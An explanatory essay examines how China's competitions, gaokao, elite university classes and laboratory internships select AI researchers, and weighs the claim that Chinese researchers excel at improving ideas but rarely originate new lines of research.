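# How China Selects Its AI Researchers, and Whether It Produces "Zero-to-One" Breakthroughs

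## The claim and the background needed to judge it

China educates more of the world's leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) than any other country. It finds them early, through school science competitions, a national university entrance examination (the gaokao), small undergraduate classes for the strongest entrants, and companies that recruit students before they graduate. A common claim is that these researchers are excellent at improving ideas that others have shown to work (going "from one to ten") but rarely start new lines of research (going "from zero to one").

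Zero-to-one work opens a line of research or creates a kind of product that did not exist before. One-to-ten work, which Chinese writers also call "one to a hundred", improves, scales or applies something already shown to work. The standard example of zero-to-one work in today's AI is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Almost every large language model (a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to write, reason and produce code) now uses it. Building language models on the transformer became a paradigm, a way of posing and solving problems that a whole field adopts. An engineer who makes a transformer run at a tenth of the cost is doing one-to-ten work, which may be harder than coming up with the original idea and worth more money.

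### Who makes the claim

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on openly released language models, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026. His essay that May, Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, refers to a "known stereotype" that researchers from China seldom do creative, "field-spawning, 0-to-1" academic work. The essay does not test whether the stereotype is true. It also credits these researchers with a willingness to do the unglamorous work, spread over hundreds of components, that makes a language model better. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by someone on the same trip, calls "America innovates, China imitates" a tired but still useful cliché. It points out that the founder of DeepSeek, the best known of the Chinese laboratories, began hiring language-model researchers only after OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular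 in late 2022. The piece also counts Chinese robots, image generators and efficiency methods as genuine advances.

Chinese founders and scientists say much the same. In July 2024 a Chinese business publication interviewed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In the translation, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the interviewer describes a prevailing belief that Americans excel at "0-to-1" technical innovation and Chinese companies at "1-to-10" application. Liang did not dispute the record. People often spoke of China being a year or two behind, Liang said, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". A company can cut a two-year delay to two months and still be imitating, so a Chinese model that nearly matches the best American one does not refute Liang's claim.

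In January 2026 Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to the Chinese internet company Tencent, made a similar point at a summit in Beijing. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao saw an enormous number of very strong people in China but perhaps not "enough people willing to break new paradigms or take very risky bets". The moderator asked the panel how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in AI within three to five years. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20% and called that very optimistic.

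Not everyone in the industry agrees. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* translates a discussion on Chinese state television in which the start-up founder Wang Qian recalled constant doubts, two or three years earlier, about whether China had enough talent. Wang said most people now accept that China is comparable to the United States in talent and frontier research. Liang's emphasis has shifted too. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that, in a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that leaked in July, Liang attributed the gap with American laboratories to computing power. The shift is smaller than it seems, since Liang had already complained in 2024 about American bans on exporting advanced chips.

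Testimony from insiders deserves some weight because people seldom criticize their own side without a reason, but these speakers have something to gain from doing so. A founder who says that rivals only imitate is also advertising to ambitious recruits, and an official who complains about a lack of originality is often asking for money or reform. The testimony shows that the belief is widespread in China, but it doesn't establish that the belief is true.

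### Where "zero to one" comes from

Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal, popularized the phrase "zero to one" in English. Thiel (2014), in *The Challenge of the Future*, an excerpt from the book *Zero to One*, distinguished two forms of progress. Horizontal progress, or going "from 1 to n", means copying things that work, such as taking one typewriter and building a hundred. Vertical progress, or going "from 0 to 1", means doing something nobody has done, such as taking a typewriter and building a word processor. Thiel's main example of horizontal progress was China, which had copied railways, air conditioning and even whole cities from the developed world. He was describing how a poor country catches up and did not discuss the creativity of Chinese scientists.

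In China the phrase became a science policy slogan. The Chinese translation of Thiel's book came out in 2015 as 从0到1, "from 0 to 1". The same characters appear in the title of *加强“从0到1”基础研究工作方案*, a work plan for strengthening "from 0 to 1" basic research, which does not mention Thiel. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued the plan on 21 January 2020 together with the state planning commission, the Ministry of Education, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National Natural Science Foundation. Its stated purpose is to address the lack of original "0 to 1" results in China's basic research. The plan describes such work as opening new fields, proposing new theories and developing new methods, and it puts AI first in a list of technologies whose underlying scientific problems should receive long-term support.

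The slogan spread quickly. Sichuan University set up a "From 0 to 1" grant scheme under 2020 rules, with applications open at any time and failure explicitly tolerated. In *Xi Jinping’s Sept. 2020 Speech on Science and Technology Development*, China's president urged scientists to make more and more "from zero to one" breakthroughs (Xi, 2020). Four years later, in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, Xi (2024) listed many Chinese achievements, from quantum technology to a Moon landing, but described the country's capacity for original innovation as "still relatively weak".

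The phrase "zero to one" has had at least two meanings. Thiel used it for products and companies, while the Chinese ministries used it for basic science. People who apply it to AI researchers usually mean something in between, because in AI a single idea can be a scientific result and become a product within a year or two.

### Two older questions

The British biochemist and historian Joseph Needham asked why modern science arose in Europe and not in China, which by his account had for centuries been better than the West at putting knowledge of nature to practical use. Scholars still disagree, and Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* sets out several answers. The economist Justin Yifu Lin blamed the imperial civil service examinations, which drew able people into a rigid and hierarchical form of study. Wu Guosheng, a historian of science at Tsinghua University in Beijing,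 holds that Chinese culture lacked a tradition of pursuing knowledge for its own sake and had a very strong one of learning for use. Huang Ping, a policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, applies Wu's answer to AI. Huang thinks China is weak from 0 to 1 and strong from 1 to 10, and should accept this by spending less on basic research and using government demand to help companies scale up applications. That advice runs against the 2020 plan. It also assumes that China is weak in original work, which Huang treats as largely undisputed and does not measure. Such a broad cultural explanation also has trouble with particular cases. Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee both studied at universities in wartime China, and in 1956, working in the United States, they overturned a basic assumption of physics about the symmetry of left and right.

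The other question comes from Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who trained and taught at the California Institute of Technology, left the United States in 1955 after years under suspicion as a communist, and went on to lead China's missile programme. In 2005 Qian, then 93, told the visiting premier, Wen Jiabao, that no Chinese university had yet learned how to train inventive scientists, and asked why the country's schools kept failing to produce outstanding people. In a conversation that the *People's Daily* printed after his death in 2009, he contrasted Chinese universities with Caltech, where a student had to think of what others had not. In China, he complained, people at universities repeated what others had said and did not dare to go further. Educators in China still call this "the Qian Xuesen question". It is narrower than Needham's and easier to test, because Qian blamed a way of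 teaching, which a country can change within a generation. Many of the young researchers who now build Chinese language models were small children in 2005, so much of their schooling came after Qian asked his question.

### How AI research becomes public

Judging the claim means looking at what AI researchers produce, which reaches the public in a few different forms. The traditional form is the conference paper. Journals are the main outlet in most sciences, but AI researchers send their best work to large annual conferences such as NeurIPS, where other researchers review each paper without knowing who wrote it and the organisers accept roughly a quarter. Most authors also post the paper online before or during the review. Conference papers supply much of the evidence about who does which research because they are easy to count and to trace to a university or a country.

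Companies that train large models often publish a technical report instead, describing how they built a model and how well it performs. No outside reviewer has to approve the report, and the company decides how much to reveal. A report can still matter a great deal. DeepSeek's May 2024 report on its V2 model described a new way to cut the memory a transformer needs, and the chief analyst of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the report might be the best paper of the year, according to ChinaTalk.

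An AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its developer has published the weights. A closed model's weights are private, so people can use it only through its owner's app or online service. A frontier model, open or closed, is one at or near the best general capability of its time. Most leading American models are closed and most leading Chinese ones are open-weight. In May 2026 Interconnects described the Chinese models as similar to American frontier models from three to nine months earlier.

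Chinese laboratories have practical reasons to be open. Liang argued in 2024 that a company loses nothing by publishing and that engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work. A researcher at one start-up told Lingua Sinica that without open release "no-one knows who we are". But differences in openness distort comparisons between laboratories. A closed laboratory may hold an important new method that nobody outside can see or cite, while an open one gets credit for its work. Tang Jie, the founder of the Beijing company Zhipu, warned at the January summit that China's success with open models could mislead people at home, because American models are mostly closed and the real gap might be widening.

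### The laboratories

Six Chinese developers come up repeatedly. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, was founded in 2023 and grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. It took no outside money for its first three years. In 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang, according to an article that Sinocism (2026) translated. Other Chinese laboratories regard it as the technical leader, although it is far from leading the market.

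Two Beijing start-ups, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, have close ties to academic research. Tang, a Tsinghua professor, and colleagues spun Zhipu out of the university in 2019. The company, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and went public shortly before the January 2026 summit. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that Zhipu shifted its effort in 2025 towards programming and agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Moonshot AI, led by its founder Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi models. It seemed to Lingua Sinica to have one of the most research-minded cultures of the companies on its tour.

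The other three belong to internet giants. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, has openly released its Qwen models in many sizes since August 2023. Some are small enough for a student to run, partly because a junior colleague persuaded Lin that a small model would help master's and doctoral students finish their degrees. Interconnects calls ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, China's only closed frontier laboratory. Rivals fear it because of Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China, with 345 million monthly users. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, invested 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek's 2026 funding round and hired Yao to work on its own models.

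### Talent and originality

Yao made two separate judgements at the summit, one about China's supply of capable researchers (how many it educates, how good they are and where they go) and one about the kind of work they do. A strong supply does not settle the second question, because the evidence for talent comes largely from tests such as entrance examinations and science Olympiads, which use problems that somebody has already solved. Students who do brilliantly on these tests have shown knowledge, speed and persistence, but they may or may not go on to ask questions nobody had thought of. If Chinese laboratories have founded few new lines of research, their researchers may lack originality, or they may lack chips, time or a manager willing to fund a project that will probably fail.

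It also matters whether the claim is about researchers educated in China or those working there. A China-educated researcher took a first degree at a Chinese university and may now work anywhere, while a China-based researcher works at an institution in China, wherever they studied. Yao studied at Tsinghua, worked at OpenAI and then joined Tencent. A new idea from Yao's years at OpenAI would be evidence about what China-educated researchers can do, but not about what Chinese laboratories can do.

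## How schools and universities select future researchers

Researchers such as Yao Shunyu went through a long selection process that begins, for some children, in primary school. About 12.9 million people signed up for the gaokao in June 2026, down from 13.35 million in 2025, according to Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese students to participate in annual college entrance exam* (2026). Many of them go on to degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Kerry Brown of King's College London, in *Chinese education and the plan for technology dominance*, calls the country's 5 million STEM graduates its greatest asset. Only a tiny fraction will do AI research at a leading laboratory, and much of the sorting happens before the gaokao.

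### The competition track

Schools on the competition track train selected pupils for contests in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and informatics (competitive programming). The best pupils represent China at the international science Olympiads. According to the *Financial Times* magazine, about 100,000 pupils a year are on the track, less than 1% of those who sit the gaokao.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, grew up in Hangzhou and attended some of its top schools. Qian's ChinaTalk essay, *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"*, describes the track as a series of steep cuts. Most parents at Qian's primary school enrolled their children in Olympiad mathematics classes, and some children attended six a week. Coding, Python and machine-learning courses later became more popular. Before the first day of middle school, the coding team set a two-hour mathematics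 exam, which more than 100 of the 650 new pupils passed. About 15 remained two years later. They had trained for half a day a week at first and then a full day, on top of ordinary school from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m.

Pupils who did well in provincial programming competitions could win a place at a top high school. This mattered in a city where 95,000 pupils took the high school entrance examination each year and the best school admitted fewer than 300 of them on their marks. The school filled about 300 more places by other means, including separate tests to find strong science pupils in neighbouring counties.

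At that high school, at least 400 pupils joined the Olympiad streams. Fewer than 30 could expect to reach the national stage, and fewer than five would make a national team. Training grew from a day a week to weeks or months with no other lessons. Qian describes it as close to impossible for pupils who dropped out late to catch up with classmates who had spent the whole time preparing for the gaokao.

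The few pupils who reach the top of this track can enter university without the gaokao. Each subject has a national training team, from which coaches later pick the four to six pupils who compete abroad. The five training teams have about 260 members, or roughly one in 400 of the pupils on the track. Under the Ministry of Education's admission rules for 2026, *2026年普通高等学校部分特殊类型招生基本要求*, team members qualify for a "guaranteed" place, but the university must still examine each applicant in person and may reject anyone. It should normally put successful applicants in the basic science that matches their contest, so a member of the physics team studies physics. Once a university has confirmed the place, the pupil no longer takes part in gaokao admission.

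### The gaokao

Nearly everyone else must enter university through the gaokao, an exam held over several days in early June. In most provinces it is marked out of 750: 150 each for Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language, and 300 for other subjects. Universities set a quota for each province, so candidates compete mainly with others from their own province. The British Council noted in 2020, when the rules for some leading universities changed, that most students get their places entirely on their scores.

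The examination is extremely selective at the top. In 2022, Peking University and Tsinghua together admitted 0.16% of candidates in Zhejiang province, or about one in 625, by Qian's figures. Tsinghua admitted just over 4,000 new undergraduates nationwide in 2026, including those who came in by special routes, according to He Rui's *Beijing Daily* article *四千余名本科新生圆梦清华园* (2026).

Chinese officials say the questions in the college entrance examination have changed, and Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese take 2026 college entrance exam to chase dreams* (2026) reports that the emphasis has moved from memorising fixed formulas to observation and solving practical problems. The examination's greatest strength has long been that it ranks millions of people by a common standard, and a candidate needs no recommendation letter or well-connected parent to do well. The Ministry of Education also runs campaigns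 against hidden devices and people who sit the examination in someone else's name.

Selection begins before the gaokao, as about half of middle-school pupils never get into an academic high school. Academic high schools also differ enormously. In 2024 each of the two best high schools in Hangzhou sent more than 140 pupils to Zhejiang University, the strongest university in the province, while the tenth-best sent 19. Pupils at weaker schools get much less help preparing for the same examination.

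### The Strengthening Foundation Plan

From 2003 some universities could also choose a share of their students themselves, a system known as independent recruitment. The Ministry of Education abolished it in 2020. In an interview published that year by Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, a ministry official said that students admitted this way had on the whole done well in their courses, research, published papers and admission to graduate school. But some universities tested applicants badly, some applicants submitted false evidence of their talents, and recruitment had spread over too many subjects. Academics welcomed the end of a system that people had exploited, according to Times Higher Education's *China prioritises science in university admissions reform* (2020).

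The ministry gave up a method that, by its own account, had picked good students, partly because the method was unfair. The Strengthening Foundation Plan (强基计划, *qiangji jihua*), which replaced it, has the same conflict between judging individuals closely and treating everyone alike.

The Strong Base Plan (强基计划) lets selected universities recruit students who want to serve the country's major strategic needs and who are either excellent all round or outstanding in a basic subject. In the plan's founding document, the Ministry of Education listed advanced chips and software, "smart technology", new materials, advanced manufacturing and national security as fields that needed people. But it told universities to concentrate on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, history, philosophy and the study of ancient Chinese writing, so a school-leaver interested in AI would usually have come in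 through mathematics or physics. The ministry's list of pilot universities, *强基计划试点高校名单*, had 36 names in 2020, and 39 universities recruited under the plan in 2026.

The ministry set the admission calendar in its procedures for the plan, *强基计划招生程序及管理要求*. Universities publish their rules by the end of March, and candidates apply in April and then sit the gaokao. By about 25 June the provinces send the universities the scores, excluding the bonus marks that some candidates receive. Each university ranks its applicants within a province and invites the highest scorers, up to a fixed multiple of the places available. By 4 July it gives them a written test, an interview and a physical fitness test. The gaokao score must count for at least 85% of the final mark, so the university's own assessment mostly decides between candidates whose gaokao scores are already close.

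A university may also invite candidates whose gaokao scores reach a minimum but would not earn an invitation on their own. Olympiad medals used to be the usual reason for such an exception, but many universities narrowed the Olympiad route in 2026, according to *Guangming Daily*'s *从2026年高考招录，看人才自主培养新图景* (2026). Beijing Normal University and Lanzhou University, among others, stopped inviting pupils for a silver medal or second prize. Several universities now look for a very high mark in a single gaokao subject instead. For some courses at Central South University, for example, 145 out of 150 in mathematics is enough for an invitation.

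Zhang Jiayong, a researcher at the China National Academy of Educational Sciences, gave *Guangming Daily* several reasons for the change. There are only about 1,400 medallists, equal to 7.8% of the 18,000 places the plan reportedly offered in 2026. Medallists may be less good at applying their skills to other subjects. Competition training also depends on coaches and equipment that only a few schools have, so relying on gaokao marks opens the plan to many more pupils. Zhang's colleague Chu Zhaohui was more worried about standardised examinations. Chu said the plan was meant for students with an outstanding strength in one field, and argued that such examinations should not hold talent back too early. A mark of 145 in mathematics is a compromise between the two positions, because it rewards strength in one subject but measures it with the common examination.

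The figure of 18,000 places is uncertain. According to press reports, the plan would grow to that size from about 10,000 places, a rise of 80%. But an article reporting this increase also gives 483 places for candidates from Henan, 35 more than in 2025, and 545 for Shandong, 38 more. Both are increases of about 8%. If those two provinces are typical, the plan grew by much less than 80%.

The plan also changes how universities teach. *推动强基计划提质增效 夯实基础研究人才培养根基* (Cheng Jianping and Yu Jihong, 2026) draws on the experience of Beijing Normal University and describes small classes, a mentor for each student and a path that links the bachelor's degree to a master's and a doctorate. Students can also lose their places. At Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, the School of Physics reviews its students in the plan every year. Its published results, *物理学院2026年强基计划学生综合考核和动态管理结果* (2026), cover 35 students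 who entered in 2024 and 2025. Twenty-five passed, and the other ten moved to the ordinary physics class. Seven students from outside the plan took places in it, two of them from optoelectronic engineering. In both year groups, every student who passed had a higher grade average than every student who failed. Students nearing graduation take a separate assessment that governs their move to the postgraduate stage.

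Nearly three in ten students therefore lost their places in a single year, mostly or entirely because of their course grades. Giving outsiders a second chance makes the class fairer and corrects admission mistakes, but it also gives students a strong reason to protect their grades. Spending a term on a research problem that goes nowhere is riskier for them than concentrating on coursework.

### The elite classes

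The best-known elite class for computer science, Tsinghua's Yao Class, is older than the plan. Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, who won the Turing Award (the highest honour in computer science) in 2000, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and founded the class in 2005 to train undergraduates who could match those of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. It is named after him, not after Yao Shunyu, the Tencent researcher who studied in it. The class has drawn on Olympiad medallists, the highest gaokao scorers and students who pass a further test after arriving at Tsinghua.

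Teaching in the Yao Class is very different from exam drilling. Tsinghua University's *Yao Class* describes a curriculum taught entirely in English, with tracks in computer science, AI and quantum information. Each student has an individual "pre-research" programme, spends time at a foreign university, and devotes the whole final year to research. An earlier version of the curriculum, described in Tsinghua University's *Welcome to Yao Class*, required at least 168 credits, including 15 for a term of research practice and 15 for a term of thesis work. The courses leaned towards theory. Second-year students took algorithm design, the theory of computation, cryptography and game theory, and machine learning came in the third year. Four students a year could spend a term at MIT. Students are still ranked against each other after admission, through third-year competition for the Yao Award, which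 has one or two first prizes.

Andrew Yao added an AI class, the Zhi Class, in 2019. Peking University opened its Turing Class in 2017 with help from John Hopcroft, an American Turing Award winner. It later opened a General AI Class under Zhu Songchun, who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. *Driving AI Excellence* (Zhao, 2025), a policy brief from the National University of Singapore, treats the Yao Class and the two Peking University classes as the models for the rest of the country.

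The Ministry of Education runs a national scheme for training top students in basic subjects. In 2020 it planned to set up about 85 training bases that year, in 17 fields ranging from computer science to philosophy. Admission to ordinary AI courses has grown even faster, and more than 500 universities now offer them. In 2026 leading universities again added undergraduate places in AI and chip design (Zou 2026, *Top universities to expand enrollment*). Xi'an Jiaotong University said it would also enlarge its class named after Qian Xuesen.

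Futao Huang of Hiroshima University warns in *Can China's universities power it to victory in the global AI race?* (Packer and Huang, 2025) that many top universities have enrolled more AI students without a matching increase in staff, research money or laboratories. A class of 30 can give every student a supervisor and a year of research, but a university that admits hundreds of extra students a year will struggle to do the same, even if their gaokao marks are just as high.

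### An illustration of what filtering can do

The following example illustrates how much a country can gain by choosing from a very large pool. Its numbers are invented and are not an estimate for China. Suppose every candidate takes one test, the scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, and the 1,000 highest scorers get in. Statisticians measure distance from the average in standard deviations. About one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above the average, and about one in 740 scores more than three above it.

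If a fraction *p* of candidates gets in, the average score of those chosen is φ(*z*)/*p*, where *z* is the cut-off score and φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at that score. With 10 million candidates for 1,000 places, *p* is 0.0001, the cut-off is 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, and the successful candidates average 3.96. With 1 million candidates for the same number of places, *p* is 0.001, the cut-off is 3.09, and the average is 3.37.

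A test score is useful only as a sign of research ability, and it is an imperfect one. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.5 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The average research ability of the people chosen is then half their average score, or 1.98 standard deviations above the mean for the large pool and 1.68 for the small one. A pool ten times larger has raised ability by only 0.30 standard deviations. If the smaller country uses a test with a correlation of 0.6, its 1,000 people average 2.02, slightly more than those from the large pool. In this example, a modest improvement in the test raises ability about as much as adding nine million candidates.

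The test selects people who are very able on average, but it misses nearly all of the most able. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with research ability, only about 23 of the 1,000 people in the large pool with the greatest research ability are among the 1,000 highest scorers. If the correlation is 0.6, about 49 are. A country that wants to benefit from the people the test misses has to give them another way in.

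Repeated filtering helps if each stage measures something new. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, unrelated errors and equally spread marks, their equally weighted average has a correlation of 0.63 with ability. The correlation is only 0.56 if one test counts for 85% and the other for 15%, which is the most weight the Strengthening Foundation Plan allows for anything other than the gaokao. A second examination that rewards the same skills as the first adds even less, because people who were lucky or well coached in one will tend to be so in the other.

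Test scores may predict the ability to do zero-to-one research, which opens a new line of work, less well than the ability to improve an existing line. If the correlation for original work were only 0.3, the people chosen from the large pool in the example would average 1.19 on that ability, compared with 1.98 for research in general, and those from the small pool would average 1.01. Tests that predict originality poorly make every country's selection less original, but on their own they would not put a large country behind a smaller one that used equally poor tests.

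### What the tests measure

Data linking Olympiad results to later research is scarce, and the best comes from mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) tracked the later publications of people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations. The relation held even though all the contestants were exceptionally good, a level at which a test might be expected to stop being informative. Contestants from poorer countries were less likely to become productive mathematicians than those with equally high scores from rich countries, so a country can fail to develop the talent that a score identifies. However, AI research resembles an Olympiad less than mathematics does, and paper and citation counts do not distinguish work that opens a field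 from work that extends one.

The main study of ordinary university students, a much larger group, is *Skill levels and gains in university STEM education in China, India, Russia and the United States* (Loyalka et al., *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2021). It tested tens of thousands of computer science and electrical engineering students in the four countries, and tested students more than once to measure their improvement. The tests covered critical thinking, such as judging whether evidence supports a conclusion, and academic skills, mainly mathematics and physics. American students became better at critical thinking over four years, while students in China, India and Russia did not. Indian and Russian students improved in academic skills during the first two years, but Chinese students did not.

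In Qian's summary of the study, the average Chinese student entered university well ahead of even the top students in India and Russia, but only Chinese students at elite institutions improved noticeably once there. This fits a system that puts most of its effort into getting pupils through the gaokao and concentrates its university resources on a small group. Schools seem to teach a great deal and many universities rather little, which makes it hard to generalize about Chinese education as a whole.

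*Computer science skills across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (Loyalka et al., 2019) compared final-year students' scores on a computer science test. American students scored 0.76 to 0.88 standard deviations higher than students in the other three countries, and about the same as students at elite institutions there. Students at elite American institutions scored about 0.85 standard deviations higher than students at elite institutions in the other countries. The paper's "elite" category includes many more universities than the few with famous classes, so the result does not describe the Yao Class.

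Both studies are dated. The students entered university before the Strengthening Foundation Plan and the recent growth in AI courses, and many of the people now building models in Chinese laboratories are younger. Neither study tested the students on research. The studies show that a Chinese degree added less to measurable skill than an American one did, but they don't show whether it made graduates any less inventive.

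### The case against the pipeline

Qian does not dispute that the system produces outstanding researchers, but objects to the harm it does to those it eliminates. Qian calls the method a "human sea attack" because so many talented children enter that the system can lose most of them and still have brilliant people left. Each stage gives the winners a privileged place and leaves the losers worse off than if they had never entered. A middle-school pupil who spends a day a week on coding and fails to win a prize has less time to prepare for the high school entrance examination. An Olympiad pupil who drops out of competition in the second year of high school has lost even more preparation time for the gaokao.

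Selection continues after school. To earn a doctorate in computer science at Zhejiang University, Qian writes, a student needs at least two first-author papers in indexed journals, one of them in a journal ranked in roughly the top 15% of its field. Young academics then typically have about six years to meet publication and grant targets, or they lose their jobs.

The competition track can also harm students' health. Qian describes classmates who harmed themselves or took long breaks from study, nearly all of them pupils from whom teachers had expected the most. The essay cites a 2023 study in *China CDC Weekly*, which found that suicide had become more common among children and young people in China even as the overall rate fell. Among those aged 15 to 24, the rate rose between 2017 and 2021 to more than three per 100,000. A reader replied that the American rate for that age group is about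 four times as high. The national figures include millions of young people who had no involvement with Olympiad teams, so they don't measure the harm done by the competition track. Qian's account is better evidence of the pressure at one group of schools, but it doesn't establish how typical those schools are.

Pupils also have to commit to a subject early, which leaves less time for everything else. Many of Qian's gifted classmates did well in finance, consulting or art, but few became the scientists their schools had been training them to be. Families often had a different aim from the start. They valued a programming prize because it could get a child into a good high school, and a medal because it could get a child into Tsinghua. Qi Zhanyong, a professor of education at Shaanxi Normal University, told *Guangming Daily* that many competitions had become tools for winning university places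 and no longer had much to do with curiosity about the subject. A child who does informatics to get a school place has little reason to continue after getting it.

Defenders of the system can point to its openness. Anyone may take the gaokao, and poor families do not have to pay for the essays, interviews and activities that help applicants to selective American universities. The competition track is less open because it depends on having a coach, but it identifies children with unusual ability while they are young enough to benefit from years of advanced teaching. A pupil who has solved hard algorithmic problems since age 12 can start research as an undergraduate, as the Yao Class expects, and companies now recruit such students before they graduate. Even those who drop out of the competition track have usually learned a great deal. About half of Qian's high school classmates went to Zhejiang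 University, where the founder of DeepSeek studied.

Both sides can be right about different pupils. A steep cut does little harm if the pupils who fail it can return to an ordinary path, and the Hangzhou coding team's loss of 85 out of 100 members would matter much less if those who left could easily do so. Qian describes a track that becomes harder to leave every year. The changes universities made in 2026 may make leaving a little easier. When a very high mark in gaokao mathematics counts for as much as a medal, a pupil who leaves the Olympiad team for ordinary lessons is still working towards something the best universities reward.

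## Where selected researchers train and work

Chinese AI companies recruit students from university research groups, often years before they finish their doctorates. The best-documented group is Tang Jie's at Tsinghua. Two competing companies grew out of it: Zhipu, which Tang co-founded, and Moonshot AI, whose founder, Yang Zhilin, did research there as an undergraduate.

### Tang Jie's group at Tsinghua

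Tang, who is 49 and comes from a remote part of Sichuan, earned a doctorate at Tsinghua and stayed to teach. The group worked on data mining, the search for hidden patterns in large datasets. Kevin Zhong, who worked with Tang briefly as a master's student, called the team "notoriously intense" in a profile in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Tang pushed its members to test techniques by experiment, and some stayed in the laboratory until 3 a.m. to finish. Zhong also said the group was good at publishing in leading outlets and making money from its work. By the 2010s, ambitious programmers across China knew of the group, and its former students were joining big Silicon Valley companies.

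Yang came up through the competition track, beginning intensive programming training at 17 and competing in the National Olympiad in Informatics. 凤凰网's *11年前清华一场答辩刷屏* (2026) reports that he applied for Tsinghua's top undergraduate scholarship in November 2014, with Tang as his referee. Yang had joined the laboratory in the first term of his second year and, by Tang's account, had become a core member within weeks. In about a year he published three first-author papers at leading computer science conferences, all from a project on stopping rumours from spreading through social networks. The first described a method that split the work across many processors and ran dozens of times faster. The second described a way for the program to choose which examples people should label by hand, which cut labelling costs by 95%. The third described a way to handle data as it arrived. Yang also had the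 highest marks in his year.

Tang called Yang the most gifted student he had met in years, so Yang's record is no guide to the average member of the group. But it does show that the system can offer its strongest students a place in a working research team at about 20, problems that companies care about, and a professor willing to list an undergraduate as first author. All three papers presented faster or more efficient ways to do known tasks, but very few undergraduates anywhere do more than that.

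Yang did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, returned to help with Tang's research, and founded Moonshot in 2023. Tang launched Zhipu in 2019, a year after the Chinese government cleared the way for university researchers to start companies. He funded the launch partly through a data-analysis platform whose clients included Google and IBM.

钛媒体's *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* ("Chinese AI, an unbroken Tsinghua bloodline") traces more of these ties. Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the language-model company Baichuan, studied at Tsinghua. Liu Zhiyuan, a co-founder of the language-model company ModelBest, is a Tsinghua professor who studied under Sun Maosong, another professor there. Founders or co-founders of at least four Chinese robotics companies also studied or teach at Tsinghua. But the article selects for Tsinghua ties and leaves out counterexamples such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng,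 who studied at Zhejiang University. Founders' backgrounds are also weak evidence about the hundreds of people who work for them.

### Students who build the models

Active students made up a large proportion of the core contributors at all the Chinese AI labs Nathan Lambert toured in spring 2026, Interconnects reported. By contrast, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, according to Lambert, and people worry that an intern at Google would end up far from the core work on its Gemini models.

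Interconnected's *ChinAI mood* (2026), by another member of the same party, reports that many of the talented researchers the visitors met were doctoral students with the title of intern. Their internships last one year or sometimes two, and the companies treat them as full-time employees, with complete access to data, computing power and internal systems. Their average age is in the mid-twenties, and most come from Chinese universities and have never studied abroad.

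The laboratories said that language models are so new, and change so fast, that managers see little advantage in hiring professors or people with long experience in neighbouring fields, and prefer raw ability and fresh ideas. Lambert adds that the main way of improving models has changed several times in a few years, most recently towards agents, and that students adapt quickly because they have no old habits to give up. Professors also benefit, because no university has enough computing power for its best students to test their ideas, and a supervisor who lends a student to a company gets publishable results in return. Moonshot and Tsinghua have published joint research under this kind of arrangement.

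A long internship is also a better selection test than an examination, because it judges students on research they have actually done. But the company chooses the work, and it needs people who can improve its next model. A student who spends two years on this shows how well they can find improvements and make them work together. The company learns less about whether the student could start a line of research that nobody had asked for, and the student has less time to try.

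Some students told Lambert that they had planned academic careers but now intend to stay in industry, as many of their American counterparts do. This matters for originality if universities are where people pursue risky, long-term research, although universities that cannot afford to run the experiments are not well suited to such research in AI.

Both accounts come from the same organised trip, and the laboratories chose whom the visitors met. A reader who works at one of these laboratories replied to Lambert that the rivalry between Chinese laboratories is real and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. The two accounts agree on the age and status of the staff, which are harder to hide than opinions.

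### Early offers and summer camps

Companies have also begun to look for talent among schoolchildren. In 2026, Ant Digital Technologies, a company linked to the payments group Ant, ran a pilot summer camp that taught pupils aged 12 to 18 to use AI (Bong, 2026, *'We won't be eliminated'*). Commercial camps can cost thousands of dollars. *From summer camps to big salaries* (CNA, 2026) attributes the demand to parents who see how much AI talent is paid and hope that early exposure will give their children a head start. *China AI industry recruits teenagers to solve AI talent shortage* (Shah, 2026) features a 13-year-old from Hangzhou. Teaching children that young advertises a company and may build useful relationships, but it is far from hiring researchers.

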